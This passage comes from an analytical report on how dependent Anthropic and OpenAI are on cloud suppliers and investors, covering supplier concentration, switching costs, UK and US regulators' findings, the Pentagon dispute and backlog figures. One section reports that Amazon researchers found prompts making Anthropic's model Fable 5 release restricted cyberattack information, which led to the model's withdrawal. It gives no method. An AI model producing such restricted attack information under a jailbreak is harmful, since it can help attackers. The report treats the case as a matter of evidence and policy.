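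The notes let Anthropic use chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, but they also make Broadcom a large creditor. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic warned in its filing of potential conflicts of interest.

Anthropic also plans to rely less on cloud companies through its Anthropic Direct programme. It will lease chips and place them in dedicated data centres, while partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2bn over five years, before interest. This probably overlaps with the Broadcom leases, in which case adding the two figures would count some spending twice. In a related deal, the data-centre company TeraWulf recorded a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

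Anthropic will have more control over these sites than over a cloud provider's, and its competitors will not be running them, but it will still be a tenant. Parekh notes that some of the operators have short track records, which Anthropic listed as a risk.

### How many suppliers does Anthropic really have?

In Anthropic's 2 November filing, minimum commitments to the three clouds total $276.2bn, of which 43.9% is for Google, 39.8% for Amazon and 16.3% for Microsoft. The squares of these shares add up to 0.378, so the effective number of suppliers is 1/0.378, or about 2.6. The larger Microsoft minimum in the final prospectus raises this to 2.7. Adding SpaceX's $120.5bn brings the number to about 3.6.

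These sums are not strictly comparable, because the cloud figures are the minimum Anthropic must spend, while the SpaceX figure is the maximum it might spend. Either side can also cancel the SpaceX deal. If one gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most about $19bn from December 2026 onwards, and the effective number would be about 3.0.

The contracts also run for different lengths of time. Sean calculates that the minimums average $16.5bn a year at Google, $11.0bn at Amazon and $6.7bn at Microsoft. SpaceX's $3.1bn a month is about $37bn a year, more than the other three combined. On yearly figures, the effective number is only 2.8, because so much of the money goes to SpaceX. The yearly figures might still overstate SpaceX's share of the chips, since Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for comparable long-term capacity.

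| What is counted | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|
| Minimums at Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 2.6 |
| Those minimums plus SpaceX's maximum | 3.6 |
| Those minimums plus SpaceX until the earliest exit | 3.0 |
| Yearly averages for the three clouds, with SpaceX at full delivery | 2.8 |
| Minimums, SpaceX's maximum and Broadcom's leases | 4.5 |
| The same, with Google and Broadcom as one supplier | 2.9 |

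The last two rows differ because Broadcom leases Anthropic TPUs, the same kind of chip that Google rents to it. Google could refuse to rent out its own TPUs without taking back those that Broadcom has leased, which is a reason to count the two companies separately. But a fault in TPU software or a shortage of TPUs would affect both supplies. Anthropic's reliance on TPUs is due to grow from 2028, when suppliers start to deliver the extra TPU capacity it has agreed to buy.

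Including smaller suppliers would slightly raise Anthropic's effective number of suppliers. Anthropic has committed up to $86bn to the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, according to Parekh, and Cape Fear Advisors found a commitment of about $11.6bn to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Several of these deals depend on data centres that nobody has yet financed or built. Anthropic seems to have the equivalent of about three equal suppliers, and the most important one in late 2026 may be the easiest to lose.

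### What moving to another cloud involves

A developer can copy a model's weights to another data centre fairly easily, but the software that trains and runs the model is harder to move. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have different programming tools, memory and connections between chips. Engineers switching from one to another therefore have to rewrite or retune the small programs that do most of the arithmetic, decide again how to divide the model among thousands of chips, and check that the model still works properly.

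In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's TPUs had sometimes made Claude ignore the most likely next word. The same model could therefore give worse answers on one company's chips than on another's, and such errors can be hard to find.

Moving between clouds is much easier when they use the same chips. A developer that leaves Azure for CoreWeave can keep most of its software for Nvidia chips, though it still has to move its data and adapt to a different network and security system.

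Anthropic has already done much of the harder work. Forlini reports that the company has built software that distributes jobs across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, after what Anthropic called "years of significant investment". AI is probably also making this work easier, since PitchBook's note found that Anthropic was already using Claude for more than 80% of the code it added to its products. As rewriting software gets easier, the main obstacle is finding enough chips.

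Chips for inference are easier to find than chips for training. Each copy of a finished model runs on a limited number of chips, so a developer can place copies wherever chips are available and send each customer's request to a copy that isn't busy. A large training run normally needs all its chips working closely together. Small amounts of spare capacity at ten companies would help keep Claude or ChatGPT running, but would be much less useful for training the next version.

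### When is a second cloud a real alternative?

If Anthropic had lost a supplier that provided 40% of its compute at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 480,000 H100-equivalents to replace that capacity. That was only 2.4% of the world total, but more than three-quarters of what SpaceXAI was using. The shortfall would be larger now.

Anthropic could probably recover from losing a supplier within months if other clouds had enough spare capacity and its software already ran on their chips. Suppliers would know this, so threatening to cut Anthropic off would give them little influence over what it trained or released.

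If every cloud is full, a second supplier can provide only what it has already promised. Anthropic faced nearly this situation in 2026, when its cloud partners would not provide all the capacity it wanted. It found more, but at a higher price and from a competitor. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has rented capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. The market was therefore very tight but not completely full, and one seller supplied much of the extra capacity.

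Even in a full market, having several suppliers limits how much compute a developer loses if one withdraws. A developer that rents equally from four companies would lose a quarter of its compute rather than all of it. Most of Anthropic's compute budget in the first half of 2026 went to research and future models, so it could probably have lost a quarter of its capacity and kept serving its customers, but its next model would have arrived later.

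The effect of losing a cloud supplier also depends on what the supplier does with the chips. If Microsoft stopped serving OpenAI and rented the same chips to other companies, those companies would need less from other clouds, and OpenAI could rent some of the capacity this freed. But if Microsoft kept the chips to train its own models, there would be less capacity for everyone else to rent. A provider that wanted to hold back a competitor would have good reason to keep the chips.

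New data centres could eventually ease the shortage, but many will not be ready soon. About $213.8bn of Anthropic's commitments, almost a quarter of the total, is for deals that can be cancelled or depend on a supplier first securing something such as financing, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* points out that Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3bn of that by the end of September 2027, months after SpaceX could have left. Parekh counts at least 47 large US data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026.

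A second cloud protects a developer well against a dispute that develops over several years, because the developer can gradually send new work elsewhere. It protects the developer much less if a large supplier withdraws at short notice during a shortage.

### Suppliers that every cloud shares

A developer that switches clouds often still depends on the same chipmaker. Nvidia chips provide most of the AI compute owned by Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia delivered late or gave other customers priority, a developer that moved from Azure to Oracle would have the same problem.

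TPUs are the largest alternative, but developers that use them depend on Broadcom. Broadcom sells TPU hardware to Google, leases TPUs to Anthropic and is due to supply OpenAI's custom hardware. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it has also guaranteed $29bn of debt owed by a company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Serious trouble at Broadcom could therefore affect Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time.

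Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC to manufacture their leading AI chips, so changing clouds does not protect a developer against a stoppage at TSMC's factories.

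## Can a cloud investor control what a developer does?

A cloud investor can make some of a developer's plans slower, more expensive or impossible, but no published evidence shows an investor choosing which models a developer trains. The most detailed evidence is about Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

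### Influence and control in UK law

UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy without such a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy without determining it. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

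An investor that can veto a developer's plan to sell its model to a bank has material influence over the developer. If the investor can also decide which customers the developer pursues instead, it probably has de facto control. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an investor with enough vetoes can leave a company with only one option. The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between them and looks at the whole relationship, including votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts. For AI companies, it asks whether a contract for computing or distribution makes the developer so dependent that its partner can influence or control the developer's policy.

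The distinction decided the case, because the CMA can review a deal only if the investor moves up to a higher level of control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA did not investigate at the time, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and the deadline for reviewing that change had long passed. The CMA could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

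In February 2023, Microsoft briefed the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on its third investment in OpenAI, and officials decided that Microsoft's level of influence over the company had not changed. They reviewed it again that December, after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Sam Altman. According to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. Officials had done nearly all the work in the preceding 15 months.

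### The evidence on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA considered three ways in which Microsoft might control OpenAI:

| | What gave Microsoft influence | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and governance | It was the largest investor, could veto some financial decisions and had regular contact with senior managers | It had no board seat, and OpenAI had found other investors and lenders |
| Compute | It had been the only supplier and was still the only host for the API | From January 2025, OpenAI could get some capacity elsewhere |
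| Technology rights | It had an exclusive licence, and OpenAI needed its consent for some deals | OpenAI developed its models independently and sold products that competed with Microsoft's |

Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI's management were weak. The 2019 and 2021 contracts let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contract removed that right. From December 2023 to July 2024, it could send a non-voting observer. The board meanwhile grew from four members to ten, and Altman was the only member who also worked at OpenAI.

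Microsoft's informal influence was greater. Officials found that it had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over the company's commercial policy, though they redacted the examples.

The evidence on compute is stronger. In its early submissions, OpenAI said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. But in September 2024, it told officials about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. OpenAI was planning its restructuring around this time and had reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. However, Microsoft's internal documents also indicated that supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on it.

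On technology rights, the CMA found evidence on both sides. OpenAI gave up another plan in the second half of 2024, but the CMA redacted the details and the reason. Microsoft pointed to cases in which OpenAI had competed with it. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which targeted Microsoft's existing business customers, and in May 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. Both examples help to rule out full control, but neither required extra computing from a supplier other than Microsoft.

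The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. It gave particular weight to the January 2025 changes, which had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's computers. A year earlier, the CMA might therefore have found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, although officials did not say so. The argument that Microsoft has control has weakened further since the decision, because OpenAI can now rent computers and sell its products anywhere.

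The legal test also differs from the definition of a pole. A supplier that can delay a training run by six months might not have de facto control, because it does not determine the company's policy, but it could still decide whether the company's next model comes out before or after a competitor's. OpenAI could therefore have been free of de facto control in 2024 and still have needed Microsoft's cooperation to stay at the frontier.

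### What the UK decisions left open

The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition, because it had no power to investigate further once it found no change of control. It had worried that Microsoft might restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models, which would hurt rival clouds and makers of office software. It said its decision did not mean there were no competition concerns, and the decision covered the partnership only "in its current form".

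The CMA also closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In September 2024, it found that it could not review the Amazon partnership because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. In November 2024, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Both decisions came before the much larger contracts of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how dependent Anthropic is now.

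### The November 2023 crisis

Microsoft evidently did not control OpenAI on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had by then committed $13bn, but the board gave it less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. The CMA found that the dismissal was unrelated to the companies' partnership.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft wanted him reinstated or, failing that, wanted to hire him and his staff. Two days after the dismissal, it announced that it had hired him to run a new AI lab. On 20 November, a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed it would hire anyone who wanted to come. Altman was back by the evening of 21 November, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, agreed to leave the board.

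Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology made the offer more credible. In an interview that week, quoted by FTC staff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He was exaggerating a little, since Microsoft's licence excluded AGI and most of the people still worked for OpenAI. But staff who moved to Microsoft could have kept working on much of the same technology, which no other employer could have offered them.

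The CMA found that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but his executives organised the petition and the staff signed it. The CMA also found that Microsoft's views on the new directors were not decisive.

Microsoft's job offers would probably have achieved little if most OpenAI employees had supported the board. But the board, though it could legally dismiss the chief executive, could not make the dismissal last when the staff had somewhere else to go. Even without a vote, an investor with computers and a licence to the technology can greatly strengthen one side of an internal dispute.

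### OpenAI's search for capacity in 2024

By 2024, OpenAI wanted more computers than Microsoft could supply, and wanted them faster. In July, Microsoft told investors it was "constrained on AI capacity". FTC staff cite an October report by The Information that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to use another supplier, and Microsoft wanted to keep its largest AI customer.

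At first, Microsoft remained the intermediary when OpenAI used another provider's computers. In June 2024, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI announced that they would extend Azure onto Oracle's computers, so OpenAI could use Oracle's capacity through Microsoft's platform. In January 2025, Microsoft agreed to looser terms that made Stargate possible, and OpenAI promised to buy more from Azure.

OpenAI got most of what it wanted, though later than it had hoped. The CMA cites the result as an example of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests. The example is only partly convincing, because Microsoft was short of computers, which made its exclusive right to supply them less valuable. It gave up sales that it would have struggled to deliver and kept the API, which it could serve. Nobody knows whether Microsoft would have agreed with plenty of spare chips.

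### The failed purchase of Windsurf

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology may have prevented OpenAI from completing an acquisition in 2025. OpenAI reportedly agreed that spring to pay about $3bn for Windsurf, whose AI coding tool competed with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Because Microsoft had broad rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, it could have gained access to Windsurf's technology after the purchase. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI wanted to prevent this and that the two companies disagreed about it.

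OpenAI's exclusive period for buying Windsurf ran out in July. Google then paid about $2.4bn to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers. A few days later, the coding company Cognition bought the rest of the business.

Press reports, based largely on unnamed sources, described Microsoft's rights as one obstacle to the deal, but these reports are not good enough evidence that the rights caused it to fail. There is no public evidence that Microsoft vetoed the purchase. The rights could have hindered the deal without a veto, because if everything a developer buys becomes available to its investor, the founders of a company that competes with that investor have a reason to sell to someone else.

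Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft got Windsurf, so a competitor of both gained most from the dispute. The October 2025 agreement exempted OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence, but the companies announced no similar exemption for software businesses that OpenAI might buy, so the same problem could come up again while the licence lasts.

### What cloud investors can see

FTC staff describe three kinds of rights that cloud providers had over their partners, to varying degrees:

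- **Consultation.** In at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives could advise the developer. At least one provider also received advance notice of important decisions.
- **Control.** A provider could have some control through the developer's board. Microsoft had its observer seat at OpenAI for a few months, and the investor Reid Hoffman served on both companies' boards for over three years, until 2023.
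- **Exclusivity.** Some agreements gave the provider exclusive or preferential treatment, or guaranteed that other clouds would not get better terms. One provider had asked for equal treatment on prices, features and marketing, as well as on release dates.

Advance notice is much weaker than a veto. It would not let a provider stop a developer from releasing a model, but it could give the provider time to object or prepare a competing product. Staff also found internal documents in which the companies discussed the possibility of a cloud provider buying its partner outright, though other documents showed less enthusiasm for the idea.

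The study reveals more about the information that passes between the companies. At least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one company also worked inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology.

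Some providers wanted this information to build competing models. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. An FTC blog post about the study quotes another internal document, in which a provider wrote that a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models. Such information can make an investor less dependent on a developer, though it does not let the investor give the developer orders. An investor with a good model of its own loses less if it stops cooperating, so its threats to do so are more believable.

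Developers gained information too. They received technical help from their partners' engineers and influenced the design of the chips they would later use. Staff anonymised most of this evidence, so it does not establish that Amazon or Google could see everything at Anthropic that Microsoft could see at OpenAI.

### The commissioners' objections

The FTC voted 5–0 to publish the study in January 2025, but two Republican commissioners objected to Section 5, where staff discussed possible harms to competition. Staff suggested that a cloud provider might withhold computing power from developers it had not invested in, that contracts might make it harder for developers to switch providers, and that providers might misuse what they learned.

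Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation and advised readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism". His objection to the predictions is reasonable, because staff had themselves said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their study. It is weaker for switching costs, because staff had some evidence for those. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

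Ferguson shared some of the staff's worry. Three days before he became the FTC's chairman, he wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the agency should make sure those companies did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers. He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle the industry or push it abroad.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed with him about Section 5 and also asked whether contracts between cloud providers and developers might include terms that restrict what users can say or see. She did not identify such a term in any of the three partnerships. Her question still matters for independence, because a supplier's acceptable-use rules could shape how a model behaves even if the supplier owns no shares in the developer.

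### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

In August 2024, a court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. That November, the US Department of Justice asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic opposed the forced sale, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the proposal in March, saying that it could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead that Google notify the authorities before making new AI investments. In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Judge Amit Mehta did not order Google to sell its stakes, but he barred it from exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app.

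Anthropic's opposition to a forced sale is evidence that it valued Google's money, but a company that depends on an investor also has good reason to defend that investor. A sale would also have left part of the problem unsolved, because even after selling every share, Google could have rented Anthropic its computers, seen its prices on Vertex AI and competed with it through Gemini. The argument about lost funding is weaker now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and it has plenty of cash, though a very large sale could still push down the share price.

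By 2026, competition authorities in the UK and EU were paying more attention to the cloud market as a whole. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry group recommended that the authority consider using its newer digital-markets powers against Amazon and Microsoft, starting in early 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should face the extra duties that EU law places on "gatekeepers", and aimed to finish within about a year. Rules on either company could help developers by making it easier to switch clouds, but they would not affect shareholdings or the minimum sums that developers have promised to spend.

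Two of the most forceful US interventions of 2026 came from officials concerned with national security, and both affected Anthropic and involved its cloud investors.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The first dispute was about how the US military could use Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon considered such restrictions a security risk. Talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to US adversaries.

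Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, so the government could pressure Anthropic through them. Hegseth had said publicly that he would stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. If he had, the three companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and a developer that relied on them for computing and sales.

The formal order was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company said in a statement quoted by CNN that Claude could stay available to all its customers except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon made similar statements. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Amazon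 even kept Claude on GovCloud, its service for government work.

The cloud providers did comply with the order itself. *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reports that Amazon helped customers move their Pentagon work to other models. Anthropic also had to stop working with the military contractor Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

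In a proposed brief dated 10 March, Microsoft (2026) also supported Anthropic's request that the court suspend the designation. Microsoft had its own business to protect, because it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its contractors no transition period. Microsoft asked only for a pause on existing contracts while the court considered the case. But it agreed with Anthropic that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, and said that autonomous machines should not be able to start a war.

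Courts split over the designations. In August, a California judge, Rita Lin, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Lin's ruling was still in effect (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). CCIA, an industry association, argued that the appeals decision left contractors less certain about what might count as a risk (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*).

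Anthropic therefore lost military business but kept its cloud providers. This is an encouraging sign of its independence, because its investors could have used the dispute as an excuse to drop a competitor. But it was not a severe test, because the three companies earned money from Claude, owned shares in Anthropic and could keep offering Claude without giving up their Pentagon contracts. They might have acted differently if Hegseth had carried out his broader threat.

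### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Three months later, Amazon played a part in the withdrawal of an Anthropic model. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) compiles reports of what happened. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, give out restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June. By the next evening, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or its underlying model, Mythos 5.

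The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how the model came to be withdrawn from general release. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the model's safeguards, and a person familiar with Anthropic said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government hoped the model could return to general release soon.

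It is also unclear what Amazon wanted. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy was not the only technology executive to raise concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Amazon had good reasons not to want a shutdown, since it sold Claude to its customers and held a large stake in Anthropic. If its researchers had found a dangerous flaw, reporting it was reasonable.

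Amazon's influence came from researchers who could test the model and a chief executive who could reach senior officials. A large technology company with no stake in Anthropic could have had both. Amazon does not seem to have used its shares, contracts or computers as leverage. The Commerce Department made the decision. Anthropic needed the government's consent to keep Fable 5 available, but did not need Amazon's consent to release it.

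## How much do the cloud providers depend on the developers?

The suppliers that provide OpenAI and Anthropic with computing power also depend on them for revenue. In the three months to September 2026, OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, which Bishop notes was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. A supplier that would lose that much revenue has a good reason not to cut off a developer, even one that competes with it. Google depends on the developers much less than Microsoft does, and some smaller suppliers depend on them far more.

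### Bargaining power and hold-up

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it would get if the two stopped doing business. The side with the better alternative can ask for more because it would lose less by ending the relationship.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud provider spends $10bn on a data centre for one developer, which agrees to pay $3bn a year. Once the money is spent, the provider cannot recover it by refusing to deal. If the developer then demands a lower price, the provider must compare the new offer with what anyone else would pay. If the best alternative is $1bn a year, even an offer of $1.5bn is worth accepting. If other customers would pay $4bn, the provider would earn more by letting the developer leave.

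Economists call it hold-up when a cloud provider has already invested in a project that is worth much less without a particular developer, and the developer uses this to renegotiate. Minimum spending commitments protect the provider unless the developer runs out of money, when the provider might have to accept lower payments.

Developers can suffer hold-up too. In a shortage, a supplier could raise the price when a contract ends because it knows that switching to another company's chips would be expensive for the developer.

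A data centre built for one customer is a smaller risk if the owner can easily use it for something else. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described its infrastructure as "pretty fungible". About two thirds of its $41bn of capital spending that quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Microsoft can order this equipment late and slow its orders if demand falls, and it can use spare capacity for its own products. It also said that demand still exceeded supply. A customer that threatened to leave Azure then would have had little leverage, because Microsoft could have sold the capacity to someone else.

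In a slump, though, other customers would want fewer chips as well, so Microsoft's next-best option would get worse just when it needed it.

### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

A cloud provider's backlog is contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Each customer's share of the backlog shows how much of the provider's expected business depends on that customer.

Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677bn at the end of September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Microsoft last stated OpenAI's share in January 2026, when a slide from its results, quoted by Cloud Wars, put it at roughly 45%.

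The July figures allow a rough check of OpenAI's share. The backlog had grown 84% in a year, from about $368bn to $678bn, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. If none of the earlier total had come from OpenAI, the other customers' part would have grown to about $461bn, leaving $217bn, or 32%, for OpenAI. Any commitments OpenAI already had in 2025 would make its share higher, so it was at least about a third in July. It was probably no more than the 45% of January, since all the growth in the latest quarter came from customers that do not build frontier models.

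| Supplier | Total backlog | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677bn | About 32–45% | About 7% |
| Oracle | Roughly $600bn | About half | Unknown |
| Google | Roughly $530bn | Undisclosed | A little over a fifth |

Anthropic's shares in the table are its minimum commitments divided by the backlog, on the assumption that each supplier counts the whole minimum.

The Oracle figures come from the investor Steve Eisman, as relayed in *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk* (Neely, 2026). Neely notes that Eisman holds positions in the market, but half of $600bn matches the $300bn contract that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025.

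Google's total is less certain. The Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) puts the backlog at 3.7 trillion, presumably in yuan, or about $530bn at seven yuan to the dollar.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have committed to spend more with Amazon than Anthropic has with Google. OpenAI has agreed to spend $138bn at AWS and Anthropic at least $110bn, for a total of at least $248bn, minus whatever they have already spent.

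Investors seem to take this dependence seriously. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50bn, below the figure of about $70bn that had been circulating. That day, shares in CoreWeave and Oracle, which rent out computers, fell 8% and 6%, while shares in Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, fell 3%. Cape Fear Advisors caution that the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the falls.

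### How much of their revenue comes from Anthropic

Backlogs cover many years, so a large contract can look more important than it is to a company with large sales elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors divided the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments by each supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
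| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

Akamai told its investors that its contract with Anthropic was "no longer immaterial". Alphabet refers to its customer only as "a private company".

These percentages compare future payments with past revenue, so they overstate Anthropic's share of revenue at suppliers that are growing quickly. Nscale has hardly any past revenue to compare with, because it is a young company that has yet to build much of what it has promised.

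Another reason the percentages for the three large clouds are low is that their parent companies have other businesses. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue for the third quarter as $30.7bn, or about $123bn a year. Anthropic's average minimum of $16.5bn is about 13% of that, three times its share of Alphabet's total revenue. Losing Anthropic would be a serious setback for Google Cloud but a fairly small one for Alphabet, which gets most of its revenue from advertising.

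OpenAI matters more to Microsoft than Anthropic does to any of the three cloud providers. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1bn in the year to June. That averages about $6bn a quarter, compared with $10bn in the September quarter. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2bn in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6bn in June. This is about two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the September quarter's rate, so it is not a sign that OpenAI is struggling to pay.

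### What Amazon's stake does to its bargaining position

Amazon gets 1.5% of its revenue from Anthropic's commitment, but it has much more to lose as an investor. At the end of September, it valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7bn in its accounts, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. The holding consisted of $146.2bn of convertible notes and $92.5bn of preferred shares.

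This carrying value depends partly on accounting methods. Amazon re-estimates the value of its notes every quarter, which put them at about $79 for each Anthropic share they could convert into. It values the preferred shares at the last price it observed in a transaction, about $56 each. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5bn, $15.7bn less than Amazon did. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference but could not explain one this large. At the listing price of $83, the notes and preferred shares together would have been worth about $289bn, so Amazon's figure was not inflated compared with what investors paid in November.

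If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic and Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24bn on its holding, based on September's figures. That is more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments. A dispute would therefore probably cost Amazon far more through its investment than through lost cloud sales.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic also reduces what a discount costs Amazon. Amazon would own about 23.6% of Anthropic if all its notes converted. If it then cut Anthropic's bill by $1bn and Anthropic's value rose by the same amount, Amazon's stake would gain about $240m in value. Anthropic can use both facts when it negotiates prices.

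However, Amazon would have less reason to cooperate if it sold its stake in Anthropic. Even a shareholder that wants the company to prosper might want it to make different decisions, such as releasing a profitable model sooner.

### Who owns the customer?

The cloud providers also sell Claude. Their marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. That was about $7.8bn.

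When a business buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, AWS sends the bill, and the business manages access to Claude with the same tools it uses for its other cloud services. The business can often count the purchase towards an existing spending commitment to AWS. Anthropic provides the model and sets rules for its use, but AWS has the closer commercial relationship with the buyer.

Anthropic nevertheless counts these sales in its own revenue figure, while OpenAI excludes its sales through cloud partners. Under US accounting rules, a company can normally record the full price of a sale only if it controls the product until the customer receives it. Anthropic's method therefore suggests that it considers itself the seller and the cloud provider its agent. But the accounting does not show whether customers would stay with Anthropic or the cloud provider if the two separated.

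If a cloud provider stopped offering Claude, a customer that mainly wanted Claude could buy it from another cloud or directly from Anthropic, and the provider might lose other business as well. A customer that mainly wanted to stay with the provider would switch to another model on the same platform. Switching models is getting easier. Microsoft's catalogue has over 11,000 models, and the number of its customers building with models from more than one provider grew fivefold between January and July 2026. In January, Microsoft reported that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on its platform.

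Marketplace sales therefore give the clouds some power over Anthropic, but Anthropic sells through three of them. A cloud that removed Claude while its competitors kept it would run a considerable risk of losing customers, as long as Claude was better than the alternatives.

### Google has the best fallback

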